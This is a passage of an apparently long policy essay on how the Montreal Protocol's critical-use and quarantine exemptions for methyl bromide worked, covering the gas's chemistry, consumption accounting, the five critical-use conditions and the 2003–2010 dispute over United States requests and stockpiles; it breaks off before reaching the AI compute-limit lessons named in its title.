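# Methyl bromide exemptions under the Montreal Protocol and their lessons for AI compute limits

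## Methyl bromide and the two exemptions from its phase-out

Methyl bromide (CH₃Br) is a colourless, odourless gas that kills insects, worms, fungi, weeds and rodents. Farmers used it mainly to kill pests in the soil before planting, and fumigators still use it on fruit, timber and other traded goods. The gas also damages the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1992 the members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, added methyl bromide to the treaty's controls. They later agreed to end its ordinary use in developed countries in 2005 and in developing countries in 2015.

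Two exemptions allowed some use to continue after those dates. Under the critical-use exemption, a government could request a specific amount for a specific use and year, and the treaty's members decided whether to allow it. The last request came in 2025. The quarantine and pre-shipment (QPS) exemption excludes from the limits treatments that keep pests from travelling with traded goods. It remains in force, with no cap or end date.

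### Why farmers and fumigators valued it

Commercial fumigation with methyl bromide began in the 1930s, according to *Alternatives to Methyl Bromide* by the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), which brings together the plant-health agencies of Canada, the United States and Mexico. Pizano (2014), in *Phasing-out methyl bromide in developing countries*, a booklet for the United Nations Environment Programme, writes that its use spread among farmers in the 1970s. The booklet names strawberries, tomatoes, peppers, cut flowers and tobacco seedlings as the crops that came to depend on it. All of them were worth enough per hectare to cover the cost of treating the soil.

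Growers injected the gas about two feet into the soil before planting and covered the field with plastic sheeting, which slowed the gas's escape but did not stop it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates in *Methyl Bromide* that 50 to 95 percent of the gas eventually enters the atmosphere. Fumigators also treated stored grain, dried fruit, and empty buildings such as warehouses and flour mills. At ports they treated logs, grapes and asparagus, often because the importing country required it.

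Methyl bromide appealed to growers largely because one treatment controlled nematodes (tiny worms that attack roots), fungi, insects and weed seeds, so they did not need to find out which were in the soil. NAPPO lists further advantages that mattered more for goods in trade. The gas acts in under 24 hours, penetrates deep into a load at normal pressure and works at temperatures too low for many other fumigants. It clears quickly, so a shipment can move on. It does not burn under normal conditions and, unlike phosphine, a common alternative, it does not corrode materials. Many living plants also tolerate it.

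It is also poisonous to people. High concentrations can cause the nervous system and lungs to fail. Because the gas has no smell, suppliers sometimes add chloropicrin, an irritant, as a warning.

No single product matched all of this, and growers who gave up methyl bromide usually had to combine several methods: other fumigants, steam, grafting onto resistant roots, or growing plants in something other than soil. Yet some large producers had never needed the gas. Pizano cites strawberry growers in Brazil, cut-flower growers in Colombia, and India and China, which never routinely used it to protect stored grain. The difficulty of replacing methyl bromide therefore depended a good deal on the place and on what growers there already knew how to do.

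### How it destroys ozone

Some of the methyl bromide that escapes from a field or a fumigation chamber rises into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks it apart and frees its bromine. A bromine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), forming bromine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). The bromine monoxide soon reacts with something else, often chlorine monoxide left by older refrigerants, which frees the bromine to destroy another ozone molecule. Because bromine is a catalyst and isn't used up in these reactions, a small quantity can destroy a great deal of ozone.

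Methyl bromide leaves the atmosphere much faster than chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and solvents that were the treaty's first target. *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion and Regulation of Methyl Bromide* (Morrissey, 2004), prepared for the US Congress, lists CFC lifetimes of 70 to 150 years. According to findings that reached the treaty's negotiators in 1995, methyl bromide might last as little as two years. Cutting emissions therefore benefits the ozone layer within a few years, which made the pesticide an attractive target.

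Even a complete end to fumigation would leave some methyl bromide in the air, because the oceans, some land plants, burning vegetation and car exhaust also release it. Morrissey cites estimates from the United Nations' scientific assessments that agriculture accounted for nearly a third of all emissions, and that fires and exhaust might account for another third. These shares are rough because scientists at the time could not make the known sources and losses balance.

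### How the treaty's members count it

The Protocol's members, called Parties, are states and the European Union. They make decisions, including those on exemptions, at an annual Meeting of the Parties. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a body of experts, advises them on technical and economic questions. Its Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee (MBTOC) has advised the Parties on controlling the gas since 1992 and assesses their requests for critical-use exemptions (Ozone Secretariat, 2024). The Ozone Secretariat is the treaty's administrative office and collects the data.

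The limits apply to both production and consumption. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3* defines consumption as a country's production plus its imports minus its exports in a year. Since 1993, a country may not subtract exports to states outside the treaty. If a country makes 1,000 tonnes of methyl bromide, imports 200 and exports 300, its consumption is 900 tonnes. If 100 of those tonnes went to quarantine and pre-shipment treatments, 800 count towards its limit. Governments report the gross figures, and the Ozone Secretariat deducts the exempt amount.

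Consumption in this sense measures supply, not how much gas users applied in a given year or how much escaped. A tonne that a dealer imports in one year and sells from storage three years later counts in the year of import. Such stocks can allow a use to continue after new supply has stopped. To estimate how much reaches the atmosphere, experts have to compare the reported amounts with measurements of the air, after allowing for the natural background. In TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026), MBTOC describes this comparison and warns that errors in some countries' reports make it harder.

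The Parties then multiply the tonnage by the substance's ozone-depletion potential, which is the damage a given mass of it does to ozone relative to the same mass of the refrigerant CFC-11. They first set methyl bromide's value at 0.7, then lowered it to 0.6 in 1995 in the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. At 0.6, the 800 tonnes in the example become 480 weighted tonnes.

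This revision did not loosen the limits on methyl bromide. Each limit is a percentage of the country's own consumption in an earlier period, its baseline, and the same weight applies to both:

(0.6 × tonnes this year) ÷ (0.6 × tonnes in the baseline) = tonnes this year ÷ tonnes in the baseline

Methyl bromide is the only substance in its group under the treaty, so its ozone-depletion weight cancels out. The weight matters when the gas is compared with other ozone-depleting substances or added to them in a total.

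### The steps to zero

The baseline for developed countries is the 1991 level. For Article 5 parties, the developing countries that qualify for later dates under Article 5 of the Protocol, it is the average for 1995 to 1998. Pizano gives the two baselines as 56,084 and 15,867 tonnes, so developed countries accounted for nearly four-fifths of the consumption that the Parties had agreed to end.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex E*, a summary of the schedule, gives the percentages below. The tonnages are calculated by applying those percentages to Pizano's totals. They show only the scale of each step, because each Party has its own limit.

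| From 1 January | Limit for developed countries | Limit for Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 100% of baseline (56,100 tonnes) | none yet |
| 1999 | 75% (42,100 tonnes) | none yet |
| 2001 | 50% (28,000 tonnes) | none yet |
| 2002 | 50% | 100% of baseline (15,900 tonnes) |
| 2003 | 30% (16,800 tonnes) | 100% |
| 2005 | zero, apart from critical uses | 80% (12,700 tonnes) |
| 2015 | zero, apart from critical uses | zero, apart from critical uses |

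The Parties reached this timetable in stages. Under the version they adopted in 1995, developed countries would have made their first cut in 2001 and reached zero in 2010, while Article 5 parties only had to hold their consumption steady from 2002. In 1997, in Montreal, the Parties moved the final date for developed countries forward to 2005 and set one for Article 5 parties.

Factories in developed countries could still produce methyl bromide for export after those countries phased out their own consumption. Until the end of 2014, they could use a shrinking allowance to supply Article 5 parties for what the treaty calls their basic domestic needs.

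### The two exemptions compared

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2H* contains both the phase-out schedule and the two exemptions. Paragraph 5 sets the limit at zero "save to the extent that the Parties decide to permit" production or consumption for uses they agree to be critical, so the limit stays at zero unless they make a decision. Paragraph 6 requires no decision, because the calculated levels of consumption and production "shall not include" the amounts a Party uses for quarantine and pre-shipment. Gas for a critical use is therefore a permitted excess over the limit, while gas for quarantine is left out of the calculation for both the current year and the baseline. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* contains the same pair of provisions for developing countries.

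A critical use needed approval at several stages. In the United States, growers applied to the EPA, and the government selected the applications it thought met the test, which depended on whether a feasible alternative existed and whether going without the gas would disrupt a market. It then sent the Parties a critical-use nomination, which was a request with a detailed justification. MBTOC reviewed nominations, and the Meeting of the Parties decided whether to approve them. If it did, the EPA still had to issue a rule before anyone could produce the gas. A full round took three years, and according to Pizano, the resulting permission lasted one year.

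The quarantine and pre-shipment exemption requires no nomination or vote. Quarantine treatments target pests that a country is officially trying to keep out or contain. Pre-shipment treatments are those that official rules require in the last 21 days before export. National authorities apply these definitions themselves. The Parties have urged one another to use alternatives where they can, but a government that does not do so breaches no limit.

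The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 7* requires each Party to report how much methyl bromide it used for quarantine and pre-shipment within nine months of the end of the year. It does not require a breakdown by crop or pest, or an explanation of why an alternative would not have worked. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) traces this reporting duty to an amendment adopted only in 1999, seven years after the Parties first excluded these uses from control.

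| | Critical-use exemption | QPS exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Meeting of the Parties, on a government's nomination and after MBTOC's review | Each Party's own authorities, within the Protocol's definitions |
| Is there a cap? | Yes, the amount that the Parties approve | No |
| Does permission expire? | Yes, after one year | No |
| What must a Party report? | A detailed justification with each nomination, plus yearly production, imports and exports | Yearly production, imports and exports, plus the total amount used for QPS |

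The two exemptions have also had different outcomes. TEAP records no critical-use nominations in 2026, after the last in 2025, while reported consumption for quarantine and pre-shipment (QPS) was still about 8,000 tonnes in 2024. Ending QPS emissions would return ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes to their 1980 level two years sooner, according to a summary of the international scientific assessment by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

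But the original justifications were similar. The Parties left quarantine and pre-shipment uses out of the controls in 1992 because, as Pizano explains, no alternatives then existed for such a wide range of treatments. They allowed critical uses because some growers still had no workable substitute by the phase-out date. Why did the critical-use exemption end while the quarantine exemption did not?

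## What qualified as a critical use

After the phase-out date, a government that wanted more methyl bromide for its growers had to show that the growers could not reasonably do without it. The Parties defined this need in 1997 in *Decision IX/6* of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which hosts the Ozone Secretariat. Two of the decision's five conditions define a critical use, and the other three had to be met before anyone could produce or import methyl bromide for that use. The Meeting of the Parties left most of the judging to others.

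### The five conditions

| Condition | Who judged it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Going without methyl bromide would cause a significant market disruption | The nominating government alone | A signed yes-or-no statement; an explanation was optional |
| The user has no technically and economically feasible alternative | The government, then MBTOC and TEAP | Field trials, legal status of alternatives, costs, yields and revenues |
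| Use and emissions are as low as is feasible | MBTOC and TEAP | Area, dose, mixture and type of plastic film |
| Existing stocks are insufficient | MBTOC and TEAP, then the government when it issued licences | Yearly accounts of gas produced, imported, exported and stored |
| Work on alternatives is under way | MBTOC and TEAP | Research programmes, efforts to get alternatives approved and, from 2006, a national phase-out strategy |

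Market disruption received the least scrutiny. The decision does not define the market or set a threshold for significant disruption, and TEAP's mandate to review nominations covers only the other four conditions. For this condition, the nomination form in UNEP's *Handbook on Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2005), which TEAP and MBTOC prepared, has yes and no boxes and a line for an official's signature. In 2004 the Parties invited governments to explain how they had reached their finding, but did not require them to.

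Reviewers spent far more effort on alternatives. Under the decision, an alternative had to be available to the user, suitable to the crop and circumstances, and acceptable for health and the environment. A substitute that worked in one country could fail the test in another with colder soil or stricter pesticide laws. The Parties defined an alternative broadly, as any practice or treatment that could replace methyl bromide, so steam, grafted plants and other chemicals all counted. An alternative was available if growers could buy enough of it and use it legally. If regulators had not approved a product or had withdrawn approval, MBTOC was to recommend an exemption unless another alternative would work.

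This gave local regulators considerable influence over what counted as critical. On Canada's Prince Edward Island, regulators refused permits for several fumigants on strawberry runners, the young plants that nurseries sell to fruit growers, because the product labels warned of groundwater contamination. TEAP reported in 2022 that the methyl bromide mixture carried the same warning, and that growers in neighbouring provinces widely used the fumigants the island had refused. MBTOC had great difficulty finding a technical reason to call the alternatives unavailable, and asked Canada for an updated phase-out strategy before it would finish its assessment.

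The stocks condition barred new supply while enough usable methyl bromide remained in storage, after allowing for developing countries' needs. Disputes soon arose over how much of a stock counted as available.

Developed countries had to show that they had research programmes to develop and introduce alternatives. Article 5 parties could instead show that they would adopt alternatives once these proved suitable, or that they had applied for help from a source such as the Multilateral Fund, which finances developing countries' phase-outs. The United States reported that its Agricultural Research Service alone had spent $135.5 million on the search for alternatives by the end of 2002.

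At a special meeting in March 2004, the Parties tightened this part of the test. UNEP's *Decision Ex.I/4* described exemptions as "limited, temporary derogations from the phase-out" and asked every government that nominated uses after 2005 for a national strategy by February 2006. The strategy was to avoid any increase in consumption, speed the approval of alternatives and estimate how quickly growers would adopt them. TEAP would then compare each year's request with the strategy. A government that wanted an exemption therefore had to keep working on alternatives that would disqualify its later requests.

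### From grower to licence

Growers first applied to their own government, which had to send its nominations to the Ozone Secretariat by 24 January. It had to submit a separate nomination for each use, and for each set of substantially different conditions under which the same crop was grown. For its first round, the United States assembled more than 45 scientists and other reviewers. Two teams examined each application, and specialists from the other teams then checked the results for consistency. The US government reported that a substantial portion of the requests failed.

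Small groups of MBTOC members first assessed each nomination in February and sent questions to the nominating government in early March. The government had three weeks to answer. In April the whole committee met and classified each nomination as recommended (in full or in part), not recommended, or "unable to assess" for lack of information. TEAP reviewed the results in May and could change them. The Parties discussed TEAP's report at a preparatory meeting in the summer. A government that disliked a recommendation could then send more evidence, and MBTOC reconsidered those cases in late August. The Meeting of the Parties decided on each nomination near the end of the year and could attach conditions.

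The burden of proof stayed with the government, but the Parties also gave MBTOC duties. If the committee proposed a cut, it had to cite evidence and identify similar circumstances in which an alternative was feasible. It could not apply its standard assumptions where a government had shown that local conditions differed. Members with a financial or professional interest in the outcome had to stay out of the discussion.

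After the Parties approved an exemption, the government still had to authorise the users, who then had to find a supplier. In UNEP's *Decision Ex.I/3*, which set the exemptions for 2005, the Parties told governments to apply the five conditions again when authorising users.

The EPA listed approved uses by crop, place and what it called a limiting critical condition. Under its rule for the first year, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2004), a Florida tomato grower qualified if the field had a moderate to severe infestation of nutsedge, a stubborn weed, or lay on karst, a porous limestone terrain. One commenter asked how many nutsedges made an infestation moderate, and pointed out that none would be visible at the time of fumigation. The EPA accepted a reasonable expectation of infestation, which a grower could base on last year's weeds or a neighbour's field. So even after international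 review, growers largely decided whether their own fields qualified.

### How area and dose set the amount

The tonnage in a soil nomination came from a simple multiplication. A hectare is 10,000 square metres, so treating 100 hectares at 20 grams per square metre takes:

100 × 10,000 m² × 20 g/m² = 20,000,000 g = 20 tonnes

MBTOC used this arithmetic to test whether a government had minimised its request. Its 2022 evaluation gives a maximum of 20 grams per square metre for strawberries and vegetables threatened by soil diseases when growers use ordinary plastic sheeting. The maximum is 12.5 grams under barrier film, which holds the gas in the soil for longer. With barrier film, the same 100 hectares need 12.5 tonnes instead of 20, a cut of 37.5 percent.

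Growers could use even less methyl bromide by mixing it with more chloropicrin. Methyl bromide had traditionally come with only 2 percent chloropicrin, as a warning agent. But chloropicrin also kills soil fungi, and MBTOC considered a half-and-half mixture equally effective against soil diseases. Growers could also fumigate only the strips where they would plant. If a nomination did not give the area of the strips, MBTOC assumed that they covered 67 percent of the field. The table applies MBTOC's figures to a 100-hectare strawberry farm.

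| Treatment | Methyl bromide per treated m² | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|
| 98% methyl bromide, ordinary film, whole field | 39.2 g | 39.2 tonnes |
| 50% methyl bromide, ordinary film, whole field | 20 g | 20 tonnes |
| 50% methyl bromide, barrier film, whole field | 12.5 g | 12.5 tonnes |
| 50% methyl bromide, barrier film, strips only | 12.5 g | 8.4 tonnes |

The choice of method could change the amount requested more than fourfold for the same area of production. For 2006, in UNEP's *Decision Ex.II/1*, the Parties asked governments to ensure that critical users adopted barrier film, deep injection or similar techniques wherever feasible.

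MBTOC allowed higher doses where the law required them. Australia's strawberry-runner nurseries used 25 grams without barrier film because their certification rules set the dose, and the government supplied data showing that lower doses were less effective. The committee urged Parties to review such rules, but it did not reduce Australia's request over the higher dose.

### Emergencies

UNEP's *Decision IX/7*, also adopted in 1997, allowed a government to use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency by notifying the Ozone Secretariat. This covered cases such as a sudden outbreak, which could not wait for the ordinary procedure. The Secretariat and TEAP would afterwards judge the use against the critical-use conditions, and the next Meeting of the Parties would give guidance for future cases, including on whether 20 tonnes was the right figure.

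At MBTOC's maximum doses, that is enough to treat 100 hectares of strawberries under ordinary film or 160 under barrier film. The decision does not define an emergency, so a government that interpreted the term broadly could have treated a small crop without prior approval, but no Party had used the provision by mid-2005.

### Why critical was easier to prove than essential

The Protocol already had an essential-use exemption for other ozone-depleting chemicals, such as the CFCs in asthma inhalers. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/25*, adopted in 1992, a use was essential only if it had no feasible alternative and was either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life. TEAP's recommendations were to cover both the need for the use and the alternatives to it.

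For methyl bromide, the Parties made the test whether losing a use would disrupt a market, instead of whether society needed the use, and TEAP no longer judged that question. Alternatives also had to be assessed for the particular user, crop and circumstances. The newer test was stricter in one respect, because a government had to prove that work on alternatives was under way. The Parties had not required this proof for essential uses, although they had asked TEAP to recommend the steps needed to make alternatives available.

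The United States wanted reviewers to keep the two tests apart. According to its *2003 Nomination for a Critical Use Exemption for Methyl Bromide* (2003), many countries in the 1997 negotiations had wanted to phase out methyl bromide "and not agriculture". The government argued that a replacement for an industrial chemical would generally work anywhere once a government had approved it, but a replacement for a soil fumigant might work on one farm and fail on another with different soil, weather or pests. Approval was also slow. Manufacturers typically spent seven to ten years gathering data on a new pesticide, and the EPA then took an average of about 38 months to review it.

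These are good reasons for judging alternatives place by place. They are weaker reasons for letting a government alone decide whether a market would be disrupted, since outside experts can examine a market even when soil and climate vary. The government also argued that the critical-use test, unlike the older essential-use test, explicitly required alternatives to be acceptable for health and the environment. But the essential-use decision contains the same requirement in almost the same words.

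The United States wanted to keep some parts of the older system, which covered CFCs for inhalers. Reviewers there had approved one national total, without a separate limit for each drug, and had tolerated requests that at first ran about 40 percent above actual use. The government asked for a similar single total for all its crops, with a margin for years with bad weather or heavy pest pressure. It argued that a margin did no harm, since countries had not produced the approved CFCs that patients did not need.

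### Strawberries, tobacco, golf courses and ginger

The first American nomination covered sixteen uses, from tomatoes to food processing. Some of them show how much depended on economic feasibility and the market, two terms that the Parties had left undefined.

The EPA accepted that other fumigants could control many of the pests in California strawberries, but considered them unsuitable for some fields. About 15 percent of the nominated area was too hilly for fumigants applied through drip irrigation. Local limits on 1,3-dichloropropene, a leading alternative, prevented some growers from using it. Metam sodium with chloropicrin was technically possible, but the government estimated that it would reduce gross revenue by 24 percent on average, and therefore called it economically infeasible. The EPA also listed "time to transition to an alternative" as a qualifying condition, so a grower could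 qualify even when a workable substitute was expected soon.

The Parties supplied measures for judging whether a 24 percent loss, for example, was infeasible or merely expensive. These included the loss per hectare, the loss as a share of net revenue and the change in profit margin, but the Parties set no cut-off. In 2004 they asked each government that relied on economic arguments to describe its own method, and asked TEAP to assess the claim on that basis. A higher cost could therefore count as infeasibility, but how much higher it had to be was argued case by case.

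Decanio and Norman (2005), in *Economics of the “Critical Use” of Methyl Bromide Under the Montreal Protocol*, found that market and supply effects would make users' losses smaller than the nominations estimated. If many growers lose the same pesticide at once, for example, the crop becomes scarcer and its price rises, which offsets part of the loss from each grower's smaller harvest. They concluded that the phase-out could proceed with considerably fewer exemptions than governments had requested. Their argument also points to a tension in the critical-use test, because a shortage severe enough to disrupt a market would tend to raise prices and so weaken the claim that growers could not afford an alternative.

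Tobacco raised a different problem, because most farms had already changed their methods. The United States' *Methyl Bromide Critical Use Nomination for Preplant Soil Use for Tobacco* requested 16.4 tonnes to treat 27 hectares of seedbeds in 2006. The treated area had fallen from 427 hectares in 1997 to 30 in 2002 as growers switched to raising seedlings in floating trays. TEAP had advised against exemptions where businesses in similar circumstances already used an approved, locally available alternative, and the trays appeared to be one. The US government replied that some growers had suffered serious disease losses with the trays and gone back to raising seedlings in soil. It estimated that switching to metam sodium, the best remaining chemical, would cut yields by 46 percent.

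These farms had more at stake than the small treated area suggests. A typical farm had 0.06 acres of treated seedbed for four acres of land, so 27 hectares of beds could have supplied roughly 1,800 hectares of tobacco. The dose is harder to defend because, at 61 grams per square metre, it was about three times the maximum that MBTOC has applied since 2009 to plant nurseries using ordinary film.

The EPA's list for 2005 also included golf courses, which could use methyl bromide when laying new turf or renovating greens, tees and fairways. The United States' *Methyl Bromide Critical Use Nomination for Preplant Soil Use for Turfgrass Sod* (2004) sets out the related request from turf growers. Growers of certified turf had to keep out stray grasses that no one could distinguish by eye, and turf that failed certification sold for a quarter of the price. Some certification programmes required methyl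 bromide, so the need for it came partly from their rules. The growers asked for enough to treat 1,416 hectares at 480 kilograms per hectare, but the government nominated only 432 hectares at 300 kilograms per hectare, which cut the total by 81 percent.

Even so, the claim of market disruption is hard to reconcile with the nomination's own figures. The 432 hectares were about a third of one percent of the country's turf farms by area. Switching to dazomet, the next best alternative, would have cost an estimated $6,634 per hectare, or 64 percent of net revenue. That was a heavy loss for an affected grower, but the total for the nominated area is about $2.9 million, less than half a percent of the industry's $670 million in wholesale sales. The government ticked yes for market disruption here, as it did for tobacco. Its 2003 summary had described disruption to the affected sectors, so it seems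 to have meant disruption to producers more than to shoppers or the wider supply of a product.

Ginger was a minor crop compared with strawberries or tomatoes, but that did not count against it. The Parties had told MBTOC to apply the same criteria whatever the size of a nomination, and the critical-use test set no minimum market size. The smaller the market a government chose to consider, the more easily the loss of one pesticide could disrupt it. The essential-use test, by contrast, would have required the government to explain to TEAP why society needed ginger, tobacco or new putting greens.

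A later version of the EPA's *List of Critical Uses* records that ginger, golf courses, turf and tobacco no longer qualified. Strawberries were still on the list.

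## The dispute over United States requests and stockpiles

The first critical-use exemptions were for 2005, and the United States asked for more methyl bromide than all the other applicants together. Its request, submitted in February 2003, was for 9,777 tonnes, or 38.2 percent of its 1991 baseline, according to CBS News' *Impasse On Ozone Curbs*. The EPA later put it at 39 percent. Developed countries were then limited to 30 percent for all controlled uses, so the United States was asking for a higher limit in 2005, the year ordinary use was due to end.

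The request for 2005 was also 27 percent higher than total US use in 2003. A letter to the Secretary of State and the head of the EPA, posted by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2004), cited EPA documents that put that use at 7,674 tonnes. Of this, 6,507 tonnes, or about 25 percent of baseline, was consumption as the treaty defines it. The letter suggested that the administration might have misled both Congress and the other Parties.

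The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, led the campaign against the request. NRDC later wrote in *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer* that the request originally covered more than 60 percent of total US use, but official figures put it at 38 or 39 percent of the 1991 baseline and 127 percent of actual use in 2003. NRDC also described the exemption finally granted as a third of total use, which is roughly right only if total use means the 1991 baseline.

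### Deadlock in Nairobi

The Parties considered the requests in Nairobi in November 2003. Their expert reviewers had recommended about a third of the US amount outright and given the rest only qualified support. MBTOC had classed the doubtful cases, which came from nine Parties, as "noted". According to UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004), this meant the committee could not work out why an alternative would fail but had accepted the government's statement that it would.

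The head of the US delegation said her government had already cut growers' requests substantially and that she would seek the full amount. The European Union wanted no exemption to exceed 30 percent of baseline. Italy, the only EU country above that level, had agreed to reduce its request. Japan's delegation thought that even 30 percent was too high, and Norway, Mexico, Guatemala and the Dominican Republic also criticised the United States. The Parties could not agree and called an extraordinary meeting, the first in the Protocol's history, for the following March.

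American growers had a serious case, and they wanted more than an exemption. The Congressional Research Service (2004) reported that they had petitioned Congress to postpone the phase-out to 2015. Congress had already postponed the American deadline once, from 2001 to 2005. The growers expected higher costs, smaller supplies and a lack of workable alternatives, and feared that other countries might refuse unfumigated produce.

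The best evidence for the requests was how substitutes performed on particular farms. The EPA estimated that a typical tomato farm in the south-east would lose about $5,700 an acre if it switched from methyl bromide to 1,3-dichloropropene, because yields and quality would fall. Growers could add a herbicide to control nutsedge, but the approved herbicides restricted what they could plant next, and almost all American tomato and pepper growers raised a second crop on the same land.

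In January 2004, the EPA approved sulfuryl fluoride, a promising substitute for methyl bromide, for use in flour mills. But mills in California could not yet use it, and the approval did not cover ingredients such as sugar and baking soda, which many mills add to their mixes. TEAP thought a user might need up to five fumigations to judge whether a substitute worked.

A company that sold both substitutes told the EPA that they could replace 40 percent of the authorised methyl bromide, but conceded that this would not easily happen within a year. This supports the growers' argument about timing, but also suggests that much of the need would be short-lived.

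Other Parties were mainly worried about the effect on other countries' commitments. Several developing countries had agreed to give up methyl bromide early, on the assumption that rich countries would keep only small amounts. Their farmers would now have to compete with American farmers who could still use it on the same crops. Colombia, for example, had consumed none since 1997, without help from the Multilateral Fund. Brazil said the size of the requests cast doubt on whether the exemptions were exceptional.

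There is direct evidence that the requests slowed progress elsewhere. The Parties were due to decide in 2003 on further cuts for Article 5 parties between 2005 and 2015. Several of these countries refused to accept cuts until they knew how much developed countries would keep, because they could not persuade their own growers to move faster while use elsewhere was rising. In March 2004 the Parties postponed the decision, "preferably" to 2006.

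### The double cap

Before the Parties met again in Montreal, MBTOC reassessed the "noted" requests and recommended 44 of the 47 in whole or in part, for 8,511 of the 10,514 tonnes. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004), the committee's co-chair, Jonathan Banks, said members had given governments "the benefit of the doubt" when they could not verify a claim. Many delegates disliked this, although some thought it showed the committee needed more money and staff.

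An exchange over Californian strawberries added to their unease. A growers' representative told the meeting that the recommended amount was too low and asked for 1,542 tonnes. Banks called the argument strong and supported the higher figure. The European Community objected that reviewers should not change their numbers whenever someone asked, and that European growers had not had the same chance to make their case. Banks then said he had not meant to endorse the figure, and the Parties sent the matter back to the committee.

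The United States proposed exemptions for three years: 9,446 tonnes in 2005, 8,943 in 2006 and 8,425 in 2007. The European Community wanted the amounts to fall every year. Both, however, proposed to separate the amount that growers could use from the amount that companies could newly produce or import. This "double cap" became the basis of Decision Ex.I/3. For the United States in 2005, it worked as follows:

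| | Tonnes | Share of 1991 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on critical use | 8,942 | 35% |
| Cap on new production and consumption | 7,659 | 30% |
| Difference, to come from stocks | 1,283 | 5% |

The compromise gave each side part of what it wanted. American growers could use more than 30 percent of baseline, while new supply stayed at the European Union's preferred ceiling. But that ceiling was 18 percent above the 2003 US consumption reported in the Senate committee's letter, so companies could supply more new gas than they had two years earlier, when ordinary use was still legal.

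Tomatoes, strawberries, peppers, and cucurbits such as melons and cucumbers accounted for 78 percent of the permitted American use. Smokehouse ham had an allowance of only 907 kilograms.

The United States had asked for a three-year exemption, but the Parties approved amounts for 2005 only. TEAP had warned that longer approvals might discourage growers from adopting alternatives. Forty states and the European Community, but not the United States, signed a declaration that they would try to reduce their critical uses steadily and end them as soon as possible. Rumours had circulated around the meeting that the United States might leave the Protocol, though US officials restated their commitment to it. The rumours may help explain why the other Parties accepted such a large exemption.

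For 2005, the Parties approved 13,256 tonnes for eleven countries, with 67 percent going to the United States. NRDC later put the US share at about 90 percent in each year of the Bush presidency, which is too high for both 2005 and 2006. In 2006, the United States received 8,075 of 13,466 tonnes, or 60 percent, according to the Pesticide Action Network, another campaign group.

### How much the Parties approved

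The following percentages come from the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. Most of the tonnages are those percentages of the US baseline of 25,528 tonnes, rounded to the nearest hundred. The authorised amount for 2006 is the Pesticide Action Network's figure, which agrees with the EPA's percentage. The authorised amount for 2005 is the 8,942 tonnes approved in March 2004 plus a later supplement of 611 tonnes, which the EPA (2005) drew entirely from stocks.

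| Year | Nominated, % of baseline | Nominated, tonnes | Authorised, % of baseline | Authorised, tonnes | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39 | 10,000 | 37 | 9,553 | 95% |
| 2006 | 35 | 8,900 | 32 | 8,075 | 91% |
| 2007 | 29 | 7,400 | 26 | 6,600 | 90% |
| 2008 | 23 | 5,900 | 21 | 5,400 | 91% |
| 2009 | 19.5 | 5,000 | 16.7 | 4,300 | 86% |
| 2010 | 13.4 | 3,400 | 12.7 | 3,200 | 95% |

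The EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* stated that the United States had received approximately 90 percent of what it requested. This is consistent with the table, in which the Parties approved 92 percent of the total requested over the six years. Requests fell by about two-thirds, so most of the decline in approved amounts came from smaller nominations, and cuts by the Parties added a little each year.

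A high approval rate could mean that the reviewers were lenient or that the government had already removed the weak claims, and there is some evidence for both. The US government had cut many growers' requests, including the one for turf, before submitting anything for international review. But MBTOC admitted that it had deferred to governments on claims it could not check.

In the first round, the other applicants received a smaller share of their requests than the United States did. Governments initially requested 15,838 tonnes for 2005, about 6,000 of them for countries other than the United States. In March 2004 the Parties approved roughly 70 percent of what those other countries had initially requested. Some governments had lowered their requests in the meantime, so the gap does not show that reviewers favoured the United States, but it also gives no sign that they treated the largest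 request more severely.

The approval rate also depends on whether one counts the original or the revised request. The EPA's *2006 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* gave the request for 2006 as 37 percent of baseline, and its counterpart for 2008 gave 25 percent. The first figure for 2010 was 15.7 percent. All three are lower in the later table, apparently because the government revised its requests before the Parties decided. The approval rates for those years drop to 86, 84 and 81 percent when measured against the original figures. If reviewers' questions led the government to ask for less, the EPA's 90 percent rate understates the reviewers' influence.

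The approval rate also does not measure how well the Parties enforced the stocks condition, because a government could win approval for nearly all the use it requested and still have to take much of the gas from storage. The most bitter part of the dispute was over whether the United States should have drawn heavily on its stockpile.

### How the EPA treated stocks

In Decision Ex.I/3, the Parties told any country whose use cap exceeded its production cap to cover the difference from stocks that it "has recognized to be available". They also said governments should take available stocks into account when authorising use. They did not say whether a government with large stocks had to reduce new production below the cap.

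In 2004 the EPA ordered companies to report their methyl bromide stocks to determine how much was available for critical uses. In August it proposed to calculate that amount and reduce new production accordingly. It dropped the plan in its final rule that December and instead treated the 1,283-tonne difference between the two caps as the full amount that had to come from stocks. It authorised all 7,659 tonnes of new supply.

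The EPA defended this reading mainly by distinguishing available stocks from existing ones, since companies might be holding some gas for quarantine treatments, for critical users in other countries, or for customers who had no exemption but needed time to change methods. The Parties had used the same wording for essential uses of other chemicals, and the United States and other countries had never taken it to require using up all existing stocks first. The EPA also considered the Parties' instruction to take stocks into account "hortatory", meaning that it urged governments to do so without requiring it.

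These arguments justify keeping some gas in reserve, but they do not show that only 1,283 tonnes was available. The EPA had dropped the calculation that would have tested this, and the Parties had negotiated that figure without knowing how much gas American companies held.

The rule divided the supply through two kinds of allowance, each worth one kilogram and valid for one year:

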